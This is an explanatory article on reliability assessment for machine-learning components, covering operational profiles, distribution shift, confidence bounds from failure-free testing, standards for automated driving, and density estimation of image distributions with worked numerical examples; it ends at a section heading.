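# Operational profiles, distribution shift and conservative Bayesian reliability claims for machine learning

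## Why an error rate belongs to a distribution of inputs

Software reliability assessment estimates how often a program will fail in use. For a learned component, such as a neural network that classifies camera images, developers usually make this estimate by running the model on a test set of labelled examples not used in training and counting its mistakes. The resulting error rate holds for inputs that arrive in the same mix as those examples. If the mix changes, the error rate can change even though the model stays the same. Methods for dealing with this come partly from nuclear safety, where engineers have long had to infer reliability in operation from test results, and partly from machine learning. They cover how to describe the inputs a system will meet, how to correct or bound a test result when operation differs from testing, and how much an assessor may claim from a limited run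 of tests without failure. One method for such limited runs is conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with the test evidence and the beliefs that the assessor can justify.

### Failure probability and the operational profile

A program without random elements gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, so on any one input it either always fails or never fails. Strigini and Littlewood (1997) explain in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a report for the European Space Agency, that its probability of failure comes from not knowing which inputs cause failure or which inputs will come next. The same is true of a classifier with fixed weights.

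The failure probability per input, written λ, is the chance that the system handles the next input wrongly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, write it as an integral over the set of all possible inputs:

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here I(x) equals 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the probability density of x as the next input. If we knew every input on which the system fails and how likely each one is to occur, we could add up those chances to get the probability of failure. Engineers call this probability pfd (probability of failure on demand) for protection systems, which act only when something has gone wrong, pmi (probability of misclassification per input) for classifiers, and pfm (probability of failure per mile) for vehicles.

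Only I(x) depends on the model. Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs or situations that the system meets in use, and it depends on where the system runs and who uses it. The idea goes back to John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) defined the profile as a program's inputs together with their relative frequencies, and told testers to choose test cases in proportion to those frequencies. The usual reference, *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993), describes the profile as "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Musa's case was largely economic, because if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will at least have had the most testing.

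The profile matters to an assessor for a different reason, which is that λ has no defined value without it. Strigini and Littlewood note that operating systems' profiles differ greatly between users, so users of identical code experience very different reliabilities.

### An example with day and night images

For example, a classifier might report whether a pedestrian is present in images from a roadside camera, with an error rate of 0.1% on day images and 5% on night images. Day and night images are two classes that partition the input space. If class i makes up a share p_i of operational inputs and has failure probability λ_i, the integral becomes the weighted sum λ = Σ p_i λ_i.

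The camera's model has an error rate of 0.1% on day images and 5% on night images. The developers test it on 90% day images and 10% night images. This mix is the test profile, and it gives an overall error rate of 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. The customer then installs the camera where 60% of images are taken by day and 40% at night, so the error rate is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%. This is about 3.5 times the measured rate, even though the model hasn't changed.

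More testing on the old mix would not help, because the customer's error rate would still be 2.06%. With 10,000 images, the developers should expect about 59 errors and could then claim with 99% confidence that the error rate on that mix is below roughly 0.8%. A million images would bring that limit close to 0.6%.

The mix of inputs can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model errs on 0.5% of day images and 2% of night images. Its error rate on the test profile is 0.65%, slightly higher than the first model's. In operation its error rate is 1.1%, about half the first model's.

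This arithmetic assumes that the failure rate in each of the two classes is the same in use as in testing. If the test images came from lit streets and the customer's road is unlit, the 5% may no longer hold for night images, and reweighting day and night will not correct the estimate. The classes have to be narrow enough that each keeps roughly the same mix of inputs, or at least the same failure rate.

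### Kinds of distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers classify distribution shifts by what stays fixed. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input, or its probability, stays the same. For example, the share of night images rises from 10% to 40% while the definition of a pedestrian stays the same. In label shift, the frequencies of the true classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. For example, a new bus stop raises the share of images with a pedestrian from 5% to 20%, both by day and by night, without changing how images with or without pedestrians look. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct labels changes. For example, if the road authority decides that people on electric scooters now count as pedestrians, the correct label changes for some images even though the images stay the same.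 Drift is any distribution shift that develops while the system is in service, such as a weekly rise in the share of night images from summer to winter.

Covariate shift can be detected from unlabelled inputs, for example by counting dark images. Label shift usually can be too, because more pedestrians in the street means more images with pedestrians in them. However, the images alone don't show whether each true class still looks the same, which is the assumption that distinguishes label shift. When the image determines the correct label, label shift also meets the definition of covariate shift, but the narrower name is useful because identifying a shift as label shift allows stronger corrections. Concept shift on its own doesn't change the distribution of unlabelled inputs, so detecting it requires labelling new examples under the new rule. How easily drift can be detected depends on which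 kind of shift is developing.

We can detect a shift in the inputs without knowing how much it changes the error rate. For example, a change from sunny to overcast days might alter the images substantially but barely affect the error rate.

### What a run of tests without failure supports

Assessors of protection systems rarely estimate an error rate by counting errors, because the software they accept has passed every test. They want a confidence bound instead, which is an upper limit on λ stated with a confidence level 1−α.

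The derivation is short. Suppose λ equals some value q, and testers draw N inputs independently from the operational profile. Each test passes with probability 1−q, so all N pass with probability (1−q)^N. If q is large, a clean run is very unlikely, and having seen one, the assessor can reject that q. The bound is the value at which the probability of a clean run has fallen exactly to α:

(1−q)^N = α

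Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, describe the confidence bound on the probability of failure per demand (pfd) as the largest q that a hypothesis test at significance level α would not reject. After N tests without failure, q = 1 − α^(1/N), which is slightly below ln(1/α)/N. Since ln(1/α) is about 4.6 for 99% confidence and about 3 for 95%, supporting a bound of q requires roughly 4.6/q or 3/q failure-free tests. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate these requirements. Reducing q tenfold requires ten times as many tests. In the standard illustration, from *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 4,602 demands without failure support a pfd below 10^-3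 at 99% confidence.

In the frequentist sense, the 99% describes the test procedure. If assessors always claim λ ≤ q after N clean tests, they will wrongly make that claim about a system with λ > q in fewer than 1% of test campaigns on that system. This does not mean that a particular system that passes has a 99% probability of meeting the bound, because the frequentist view treats λ as a fixed unknown number, to which probabilities do not apply.

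Bayesian confidence is a probability about the system at hand. Bishop and colleagues argue for this reading, and they describe their own example as leaving a probability of only 0.01 that the pfd exceeds 10^-3. Such a statement requires a prior distribution, which represents the assessor's beliefs about λ before the tests. If the prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the probability that λ exceeds q after N clean tests is (1−q)^(N+1), which is almost the classical formula. The extra 1 in the exponent accounts for a small oddity in the example, since the classical equation requires 4,603 tests (4,602.9 before rounding up) while the flat prior requires only 4,602. Other priors give other answers, so the near-agreement here does not make the two kinds of confidence interchangeable.

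In the Bayesian interpretation, an assessor can also account for doubt about the argument itself. If the test results justify 99% confidence in the bound when the test conditions held, an assessor who is only 95% sure that they held, and who claims nothing if they did not, can claim only 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, confidence in the bound.

The best-known application is Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England whose primary protection system uses software to shut down the reactor. The original requirement was a pfd no worse than 10^-4. According to Bishop and colleagues, the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 10^-3 was sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system alongside the software could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the revised figure on qualitative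 evidence, and statistical testing followed after the plant was licensed. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the testing used 5,000 simulated demands to support 10^-3 at 99% confidence. For 5,000 demands without a failure, the formula gives a bound of 9.2 × 10^-4, just inside the target. The original 10^-4 would have required about 46,000 failure-free demands.

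### The conditions behind the bound

IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, sets five conditions for a bound of this kind. Both papers by Bishop and Povyakalo go through these conditions for a reactor protection system, which meets them unusually well.

| Condition | How a reactor protection system meets it |
|---|---|
| The test distribution equals the distribution of demands in operation | Engineers list the events that can trigger a demand, such as a pump failure or loss of coolant, and test each in proportion to its frequency |
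| Test runs are independent with respect to the cause of a failure | The system resets after each reactor trip, so the software always starts from the same state |
| An adequate mechanism detects any failure | Every simulated event should trip the reactor, so a missing trip is a failure |
| There are more than 100 tests | The usual targets need thousands |
| No test fails | After a failure, engineers correct the software and restart the count |

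Nuclear practice still follows this scheme. Slides by EDF Energy (2024) describe statistical tests as independent random draws from a model of the anticipated use, with every failure detected. Critics have objected to treating software runs like coin tosses. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples violate the coin-toss model's constraints. For a learned component, it is better to ask which of those constraints hold.

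Matching the test distribution to operation is the hardest requirement to meet. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers normally collect balanced training data, because they want the model to do well on every category and often do not know the operational profile yet, or expect it to change. A test set split off from that data has the same artificial balance. Developers also cannot list the possible street scenes the way an engineer lists the events that trip a reactor.

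Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions be identical. They describe software with a maintenance mode in which its critical function routinely fails. The operating history contains no use of that mode, but in the new application the input combination that switches it on occasionally occurs. This one difference makes the reliability claim worthless. The arithmetic does allow a slight difference. If the two profiles differ only by moving a share δ of the probability from some inputs to others, λ changes by at most δ. But a claim of 10^-3 then requires a δ well below 10^-3, and it is hard to see how anyone would demonstrate that for camera images.

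The day and night classifier shows how little the other four conditions help when this one fails. Suppose the testers use 500 independent, correctly labelled day images. The model has a 61% chance of classifying them all correctly, and if it does, the formula gives a 99% upper bound of 0.92% on the error rate. The error rate in operation is 2.06%, more than twice that bound.

Independence is doubtful because successive inputs are often similar. A thousand consecutive frames from one wet night show much the same scene, and a model that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. This is a problem even though a classifier with fixed weights keeps no memory from one image to the next, and so meets the requirement for stateless software more easily than many conventional programs do. Strigini and Littlewood describe the same difficulty in flight control,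 where successive sensor readings correlate strongly, and suggest that a tester may have to count a long stretch of readings as a single input. By that count, a night of video might amount to a handful of tests.

Detecting every failure requires an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct. The reactor has a simple one, but for images the oracle is normally a person who assigns labels, and people make mistakes. If one label in 200 is wrong, labelling errors are nearly as common as the classifier's own errors, which occur at a rate of 0.59%. Once the system is in service, there may be no labels at all, and a missed pedestrian can go unrecorded.

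The minimum of 100 tests is easy to meet, but most classifiers will struggle to complete a run without failures, since an error rate of 0.59% produces a failure about every 170 images. The binomial distribution still gives a bound for any number of failures, but developers must decide how to respond to them. If they retrain the model, weights change throughout the network, and the new model may fail on images that the old one classified correctly. The test count must then restart from zero, as it does for protection software after a correction, so a team that retrains every month has one month to collect evidence for each model.

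## Describing operating conditions as a distribution

To test a system on the mix of inputs it will receive in use, developers need to describe that mix in numbers. For the roadside camera, they can name the conditions that affect its images, such as weather, light, road type and traffic, and estimate how often each combination occurs. This gives an operational profile over named conditions. It does not describe how images vary within one combination, which requires density estimation on the images themselves.

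### Building a profile

Developers first choose the categories. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, does this for automatic trains with an ontology, a structured list of the things that can appear in a scene and their possible properties. Wind, for example, can be calm, weak, moderate or strong. Each combination of properties is a class of inputs, and the profile gives every class a probability. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any input from the same class. The reweighting in the day and night example required the same condition. Wiesbrock admits that developers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and advises them to divide as finely as they can.

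Dividing operating conditions into finer classes leaves less data in each. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, uses a road-sign detector as its example. It defines four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. The 52,000 images collected average about 30 per combination, but too few show heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. The synthetic images can be used to test the model but not to estimate how often it rains.

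That information has to come from exposure data, which record how often each condition occurs. For aviation, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, rank the possible sources in order of preference: real-world data, data from a representative simulation, a physical argument for a standard distribution, and expert knowledge or existing standards. They say engineers should record the source for each parameter and flag any parameter without one. For road vehicles, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, suggest national traffic surveys and meteorological archives.

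Sources like these often give the frequency of each condition separately. Suppose a weather archive shows rain 20% of the time at the roadside camera's site, and the camera takes 40% of its images at night. The table splits the classifier's error rates by rain as well as light, and shows three profiles consistent with both figures.

| Class of images | Error rate | Share if rain is equally common by day and night | Share if rain falls mostly at night | Share if rain falls mostly by day |
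|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.05% | 48% | 56% | 42% |
| Rainy day | 0.3% | 12% | 4% | 18% |
| Dry night | 2.5% | 32% | 24% | 38% |
| Rainy night | 15% | 8% | 16% | 2% |
| Overall error rate | | 2.06% | 3.04% | 1.33% |

Multiplying 20% by 40% gives 8% rainy nights, which is right only if rain is equally common by day and by night. Without that assumption, the share of rainy nights could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and the overall error rate anywhere from 1.08% to 3.53%. To narrow these ranges, the developers have to count how often the two conditions occur together, for example by checking whether it was dark during each hour of rain in the archive.

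With many conditions, nobody has enough data to count how often each combination occurs. The usual solution is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which conditions depend directly on which others, with a table of conditional probabilities for each condition. Wiesbrock considers such tables unmaintainable for a whole railway. Instead, modellers enter the frequency of each condition separately and describe each dependency with a simple function, and an algorithm computes the network. This saves a lot of work, but the modellers still have to know the dependencies. If they leave out the link between rain and darkness, the algorithm will treat the two as independent.

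### Design domain and target domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The target operational domain is the set of conditions it will meet in a particular deployment, and how often each occurs. ISO 34503, the standard for describing design domains, distinguishes the two and allows either to include conditions that the other does not.

A system can stay inside its design domain while its failure probability changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives in the same city all year. In its illustrative figures, adverse scenarios make up 14% of scenarios in autumn and winter but 9% in spring and summer. Suppose the vehicle fails in 1% of adverse scenarios and 0.01% of the others. It then fails about 1.5 times per 1,000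 scenarios in autumn and winter and 1.0 times in spring and summer. If the design domain includes all these conditions, a monitor that only checks whether the vehicle is inside the domain will never raise an alarm. Assessors can also use this kind of comparison as prior belief about the new season's failure probability.

Test data can likewise cover the design domain well and still have the wrong mix. Stefani and colleagues examined nearly two million rows of simulation data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They divided the relative altitude of the two aircraft into 100 bands, and the data filled about 90% of them. But most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the assumed target distribution spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, one measure of the mismatch, was 1.04, about twice the study's failure threshold of 0.5. By a second measure,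 Cramér's V, the same data counted as "good". The cut-offs for both measures are guidance values proposed in the study, so an assessor should choose the measure before seeing the result.

Stefani and colleagues also tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit a distribution. The test rejected even a variable that matched its target almost perfectly, because with this much data tiny deviations become statistically significant. Their method checks each parameter separately, so all three profiles in the rain and darkness table would pass, although the error rate in one is more than twice that in another.

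### Measuring how representative a scenario suite is

The 2025 method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues measures how far a scenario suite, the set of scenarios used for testing, is from the frequencies expected in use. It compares combinations of conditions and allows for uncertainty about the target domain.

Assessors first divide the conditions into classes and state how often they expect each class to occur, taking dependencies into account. They then observe n scenarios in real operation, of which c_i fall in class i. The estimated operational share of that class is

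p_i = (n₀ y_i + c_i) / (n₀ + n)

Here y_i is the share expected beforehand, and n₀ is the strength of the prior, expressed as the number of observations it is equivalent to. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would fix both. This method uses a set of priors, with a range for n₀ and, if experts disagree, for y_i too. Each prior gives a different estimate of the target domain.

The distance between the suite and each estimate is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class shares. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same group of classes. The output is an interval from the smallest distance to the largest, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate using the two ends of the range for n₀. For given expected shares, the largest distance is always at one of the ends, but the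 smallest can be between them, so only the upper limit is reliable.

Their numerical example has five conditions with two levels each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which makes 32 classes. Weather and speed depend on road type, and traffic depends on time of day. They generate a suite of 1,600 scenarios and deliberately include extra bad weather, urban roads, night driving, heavy traffic and low speeds. With a prior strength between 5 and 20, the distance is between 0.0011 and 0.0045, and they conclude that the suite is highly representative.

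This close match seems to be built into the example. The prior puts adverse weather at 30% of operation, and the stated oversampling raises it to about 38% of the suite. The distance can be below 0.0045 only if adverse weather also makes up about 38% of the estimated target domain. The formula gives that share if the "observed" operational counts are the suite's own 1,600 scenarios, and the example describes no separate sample of real driving. The example therefore shows how the calculation works, but not that a deliberately oversampled suite matches real use.

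The formula also gives a wider interval when there are few data. Suppose experts expect rainy nights to make up between 4% and 12% of images, with a prior strength of up to 20. If 2 of 25 observed images show a rainy night, the estimate ranges from 6.2% to 9.8%, because the prior can have almost as much weight as the data. If 200 of 2,500 images show one, the estimate ranges only from 7.97% to 8.03%. However, this range reflects only disagreement between priors, not random variation in the sample. A standard 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 25 runs from about 1% to 26%. An assessor with little data should therefore use the full spread of the posterior distribution, which the method also provides, and not just its average.

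The distance between two profiles limits the error in λ, provided that each class has the same failure probability in the suite as in use. A distance of 0.0045 is therefore small enough for a claim of 5%, but not for one of 10^-3.

### What the standards ask about representative data

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the newest of the three main documents on the safety of automated driving. It defines representative data as data whose distribution corresponds to the environment and is free of biases. But in the introduction, ISO explains that AI applications vary too widely and change too quickly for detailed requirements, and leaves each project to build its own safety argument. Under the requirements Hawkins lists, developers must manage datasets through a defined life cycle, analyse their shortcomings and trace data requirements back to safety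 requirements, but they don't have to produce a numerical profile.

Hawkins's road-sign example requires "sufficiently representative" images without saying how much difference is acceptable. The developers check that the camera is comparable and remove German signs that don't occur in Britain, but they don't compare the frequency of rain or darkness. They balance the development data so that every sign is equally common. They don't balance the verification data, but they add extreme and difficult conditions to it, such as obscured signs in fog and low light. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the resulting score doesn't estimate performance in use. The example accounts for exposure only in the permitted rate of missed stop signs, which depends on how many stop signs the vehicle will encounter per 1,000 miles.

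ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise from an inadequate function when nothing has broken. Its stated goal is the absence of unreasonable risk, and its scope does not mention a numerical profile. A revision reached the working-draft stage in July 2026, according to Serbia's national standards institute. The third document is UL 4600, whose latest edition is *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It prescribes the topics a safety case must address, and its scope mentions incomplete or biased training, validation and test data. However, it sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk.

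The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance comes closer to requesting an operational profile. Stefani and colleagues report that the agency expects data to follow the distribution prescribed for the input space and names statistical tests for checking this. It gives no numerical thresholds either.

### When to stop scenario-based testing

Developers of autonomous vehicles rely heavily on scenario-based testing, in which they choose situations likely to cause trouble and run them in simulation or on a track. The alternative, mile-based testing, is to drive until enough situations come up naturally, which can take millions or billions of miles. Developers often decide when to stop scenario-based testing by measuring coverage, the share of planned combinations of conditions they have tested.

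In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) object that even full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. Coverage also depends on how testers divide continuous quantities such as speed. Zhao and colleagues propose estimating the probability of failure per scenario and ending the tests when the remaining risk is acceptable. This probability is λ with a scenario as the input. If testers draw scenarios from the operational profile, the confidence bound for failure-free tests also applies to scenarios.

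Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning tests when some failures are allowed. Suppose the limit is 10^-3 and the true failure probability is half that. Testers need about 31,500 scenarios to keep the risk of rejecting this system and the risk of accepting one at the limit each at 5%. If they choose scenarios deliberately instead of drawing them from the profile, they can still estimate λ if they know the operational share of each class and can correct for how they chose scenarios within it.

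Zhao and colleagues also question whether scenario-based testing always makes a vehicle safer than random testing from the operational profile does. Their model has a single fault, which testers remove if they find it. Suppose there are 100 kinds of scenario, the fault causes a failure in 10% of one kind, and testers have time for 1,000 tests. Scenario-based testing gives each kind ten tests and misses the fault 35% of the time. It is the better method if the faulty kind makes up only 0.1% of driving, because random testing then misses the fault 90% of the time. If that kind makes up 10% of driving, random testing almost never misses the fault, while scenario-based testing still misses it 35% of the time and leaves an average failure probability of 0.35%. The model assumes that a repair creates no new faults, which is doubtful when the repair consists of retraining a neural network.

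Zhao and colleagues acknowledge several practical objections to statistical stopping rules. New roads and roadworks change the profile while testers are still estimating it. Scenarios may not be independent, and it isn't clear whether a scenario, a trip or a mission is the best unit to count. Wiesbrock adds that collecting enough labelled tests is very time-consuming, and recommends simulation.

Simulation adds another source of error. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but get only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%, and they reach 95% only after improving the simulator. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a 95% confidence interval of 2.69% to 2.98%.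 This interval is narrow, but it is for the near-miss rate in simulation, and the evidence that the simulator matches the road still comes from 500 real scenarios.

The problem is worse for rare failures such as crashes. A small road sample will usually contain none, so it will be consistent with any simulator that also produces almost none, even if the simulator is inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues accept that testing alone cannot demonstrate the very high reliability that autonomous vehicles need. Bayesian methods can add prior knowledge to the test results, but Zhao and colleagues regard choosing a justified prior for a particular vehicle as an open problem.

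## Estimating the distribution of images and sensor data

The rain and darkness table gives every rainy night image the same error rate, but two such images can differ in almost every pixel, and the model may fail on only one of them. Density estimation is meant to capture this variation in images, lidar scans, sonar traces and other data where each input consists of thousands of numbers.

### Why pixels defeat direct estimation

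The simplest method is to divide the input space into a grid and count the recorded inputs in each cell. This works in two dimensions. In one example, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides a unit square of inputs into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. But an image has one dimension for every pixel value. The photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, are only 32 pixels wide and high, yet with three colour values per pixel they have 3,072 dimensions. Splitting each dimension in half gives 2^3072 cells, or about 10^925. The dataset has 60,000 images, so practically all the cells are empty.

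Kernel density estimation needs no grid. It places a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each recorded input and adds up the bumps:

Op̂(x) = 1/(n h^d) · Σ K((x − X_j)/h)

Here X_1 to X_n are the recorded inputs, d is the number of dimensions, K is the shape of the bump, and the bandwidth h sets its width. *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (Chen, 2017) splits the error into two parts. Smoothing flattens peaks and fills valleys, which causes a bias proportional to h². Chance variation in the sample adds a variance proportional to 1/(n h^d), because only inputs within about h contribute much to the estimate, and there are fewer of them as the volume h^d shrinks. Narrower bumps therefore reduce the bias but increase the variance. *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets* (Kendrick, 2025) shows that the mean squared error shrinks like n^(−4/(d+4)) at the best compromise.

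| Dimensions | Grid squares with ten intervals per dimension | n^(−4/(d+4)) for a million inputs | Data needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.0001 | 8 times as much |
| 16 | 10^16 | 0.063 | 1,024 times as much |
| 1,000 | 10^1000 | 0.95 | 10^151 times as much |

The typical error here is the square root of the mean squared error. The third column leaves out constants, so it shows how much the data reduce the error, not how large the error is. A cleverer estimator does not solve the problem in general, because any other method converges at least as slowly on some density, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains.

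The distribution of real images is easier to estimate than the worst case, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, cite an estimate that ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has an intrinsic dimension of 25 to 40, meaning that its images lie close to a surface with that many dimensions. Kendrick proves that on a smooth surface, a modified kernel estimator converges at a rate set by the surface's dimension rather than the number of pixels. Even so, halving the error takes about 23,000 times as much data in 25 dimensions and four million times as much in 40.

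Vandermeulen and colleagues use another property of images, which is that distant pixels are almost independent once the pixels between them are known. The best possible error then shrinks like n^(−1/(2+r)), where r is the size of the largest group of pixels that all depend directly on one another. This rate no longer depends on the size of the image, but r can still be large. If every pixel depends directly on those within six steps, including diagonal steps, the largest group is a 7 × 7 patch, and halving the error requires 2^51 times as much data. These results help explain why deep networks can learn anything about the distribution of images, but they don't guarantee an accurate density estimate from a realistic number of images.

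Developers therefore estimate something simpler than a density over pixels. There are four common methods.

| Method | Input | Output | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress, then fit a kernel density | Unlabelled operational images and an encoder | A density over short codes | Training the encoder; each query then sums over all recorded images |
| Fit a generative model | Unlabelled operational images | A likelihood for each image, and usually new sample images | Hours or days on a graphics processor |
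| Train a classifier to separate test and operational images | Unlabelled images from both | An importance weight for each test image | Training and calibrating one classifier |
| Tag or cluster, then count | Operational images with tags or features | The share p_i of each class | Labelling a sample, or checking an automatic tagger |

All four need images recorded in operation. Dong and colleagues assume that their dataset follows the operational profile, but admit that this may not hold in practice. A density fitted to a balanced training set will reproduce that balance.

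### Compressing images before fitting a density

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Dong and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a type whose codes follow a simple distribution, and encode every image. They fit a kernel density to the codes, then decode the codes back into images, each with a weight from the estimated profile. The codes have 8 dimensions for handwritten digits, 16 for CIFAR-10, and 8 for an underwater robot's images, which have 196,608 values each. They combine the weights with evidence about the model's robustness near each image to estimate reliability.

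The typical failure is that the code leaves out something that affects the error rate. In the underwater study, the reconstructed images keep the important features of the objects but blur the background. That is harmless if the background never causes a misclassification. But images from a roadside camera might lose rain streaks, and then the density over codes could not be used to estimate how often it rains.

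A wide bandwidth can also hide detail. In the unit-square example, cross-validation selects a bandwidth of 0.2, which is fifty times the side of a grid square, so the estimated density hardly differs between neighbouring squares. Dong and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the estimate with a bootstrap, which refits the density to resampled data. The bootstrap captures chance variation but not smoothing bias, and Chen warns that intervals that ignore this bias may contain the true density much less often than stated.

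Developers can also take the codes from an existing classifier. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) fitted several densities to the internal features of ResNet-18, a common image classifier. It tested whether images from other datasets received lower densities than images from the classifier's own dataset. The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a random pair of images, one from each source, is ranked in that order, which is 0.5 for guessing.

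Kernel density estimation scored between 0.51 and 0.61, barely better than guessing, while a single Gaussian scored between 0.67 and 0.77. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on CIFAR-10. On the more varied ImageNet-200 it scored between 0.52 and 0.71, worse than the Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes. The kernel density estimate took less than a minute to fit on a laptop processor. The diffusion model took about 200 minutes on a graphics processor for CIFAR-10 and 1,130 minutes for ImageNet-200. An assessor would have no such benchmark for a new site, so could not easily tell a good density estimate from a bad one.

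### Likelihoods from generative models

Some generative models assign a density to every image directly. A normalizing flow, for example, transforms an image x by an invertible function f into a vector that should follow a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of the image is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where p_z is the simple density and the last term measures how much f stretches or shrinks the space around x. Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN predict each pixel from the earlier ones and multiply the probabilities.

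Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that such models can give unfamiliar images higher densities than images like their training data, contrary to what researchers had long expected. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured the number of bits per pixel value needed to encode new images, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images needed 3.46 bits on average, while images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers not used in training, needed only 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had about 2^3300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder showed the same pattern, but a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than SVHN images.

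*On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reproduced the effect and pointed out that it can be useful, because a model trained on one dataset may compress another even better. Nalisnick and colleagues had proposed that the effect arises because pixel values vary less in the house numbers than in CIFAR-10. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) instead found that likelihood rises as images become visually simpler.

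Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) give a further explanation in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, which is that samples may not fall where the density is highest. A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all its samples lie about 55 standard deviations away, because far more of the volume is there. A model can therefore give house numbers a high density and still almost never generate one. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) likewise argue in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a failed likelihood test does not prove the model is wrong.

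An operational profile needs to give the probability of whole regions, because λ depends on those probabilities and not on the density at single points. To estimate the share of rainy nights, developers should generate many images from the generative model and count how many show rainy nights. Comparing the densities of a few rainy and dry images would give a misleading answer.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence so far. It ranked CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several kinds of model, and nearly all of them gave the highest densities to smooth, simple images. PixelCNN++'s ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by compressed file size. Even a Glow model trained on a single complex image ranked the test images much as the full model did, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two stages of training. PixelCNN++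 was an exception in that experiment, with a correlation of 0.13.

Lu and colleagues also tested the variance explanation by adding faint noise to the house numbers. This raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which corresponds to noise of less than two grey levels out of 255. The noisy house numbers had a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10, even though their variance was still lower. This suggests that a little sensor noise could change the density of a roadside camera's image more than a change of scene does. Lu and colleagues regard it as an open problem why simple images receive higher likelihoods.

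Several repairs improve the detection of unfamiliar images. The 2019 typicality method checks whether an image's likelihood is close to the usual value, so it also flags unusually high likelihoods. The input-complexity paper corrects the likelihood for the image's complexity, although Lu and colleagues found that a similar correction left the ranking by simplicity largely intact. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, perturbs each image before scoring it, with stronger perturbations for images that less resemble a stored set of familiar ones. This restores the expected order even when the flow receives only noise in place of the image, so much of the improvement seems to come from the stored set. None of these corrected scores is a probability density, so they can flag strange images but can't supply the weights of an operational profile.

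### Density depends on the representation

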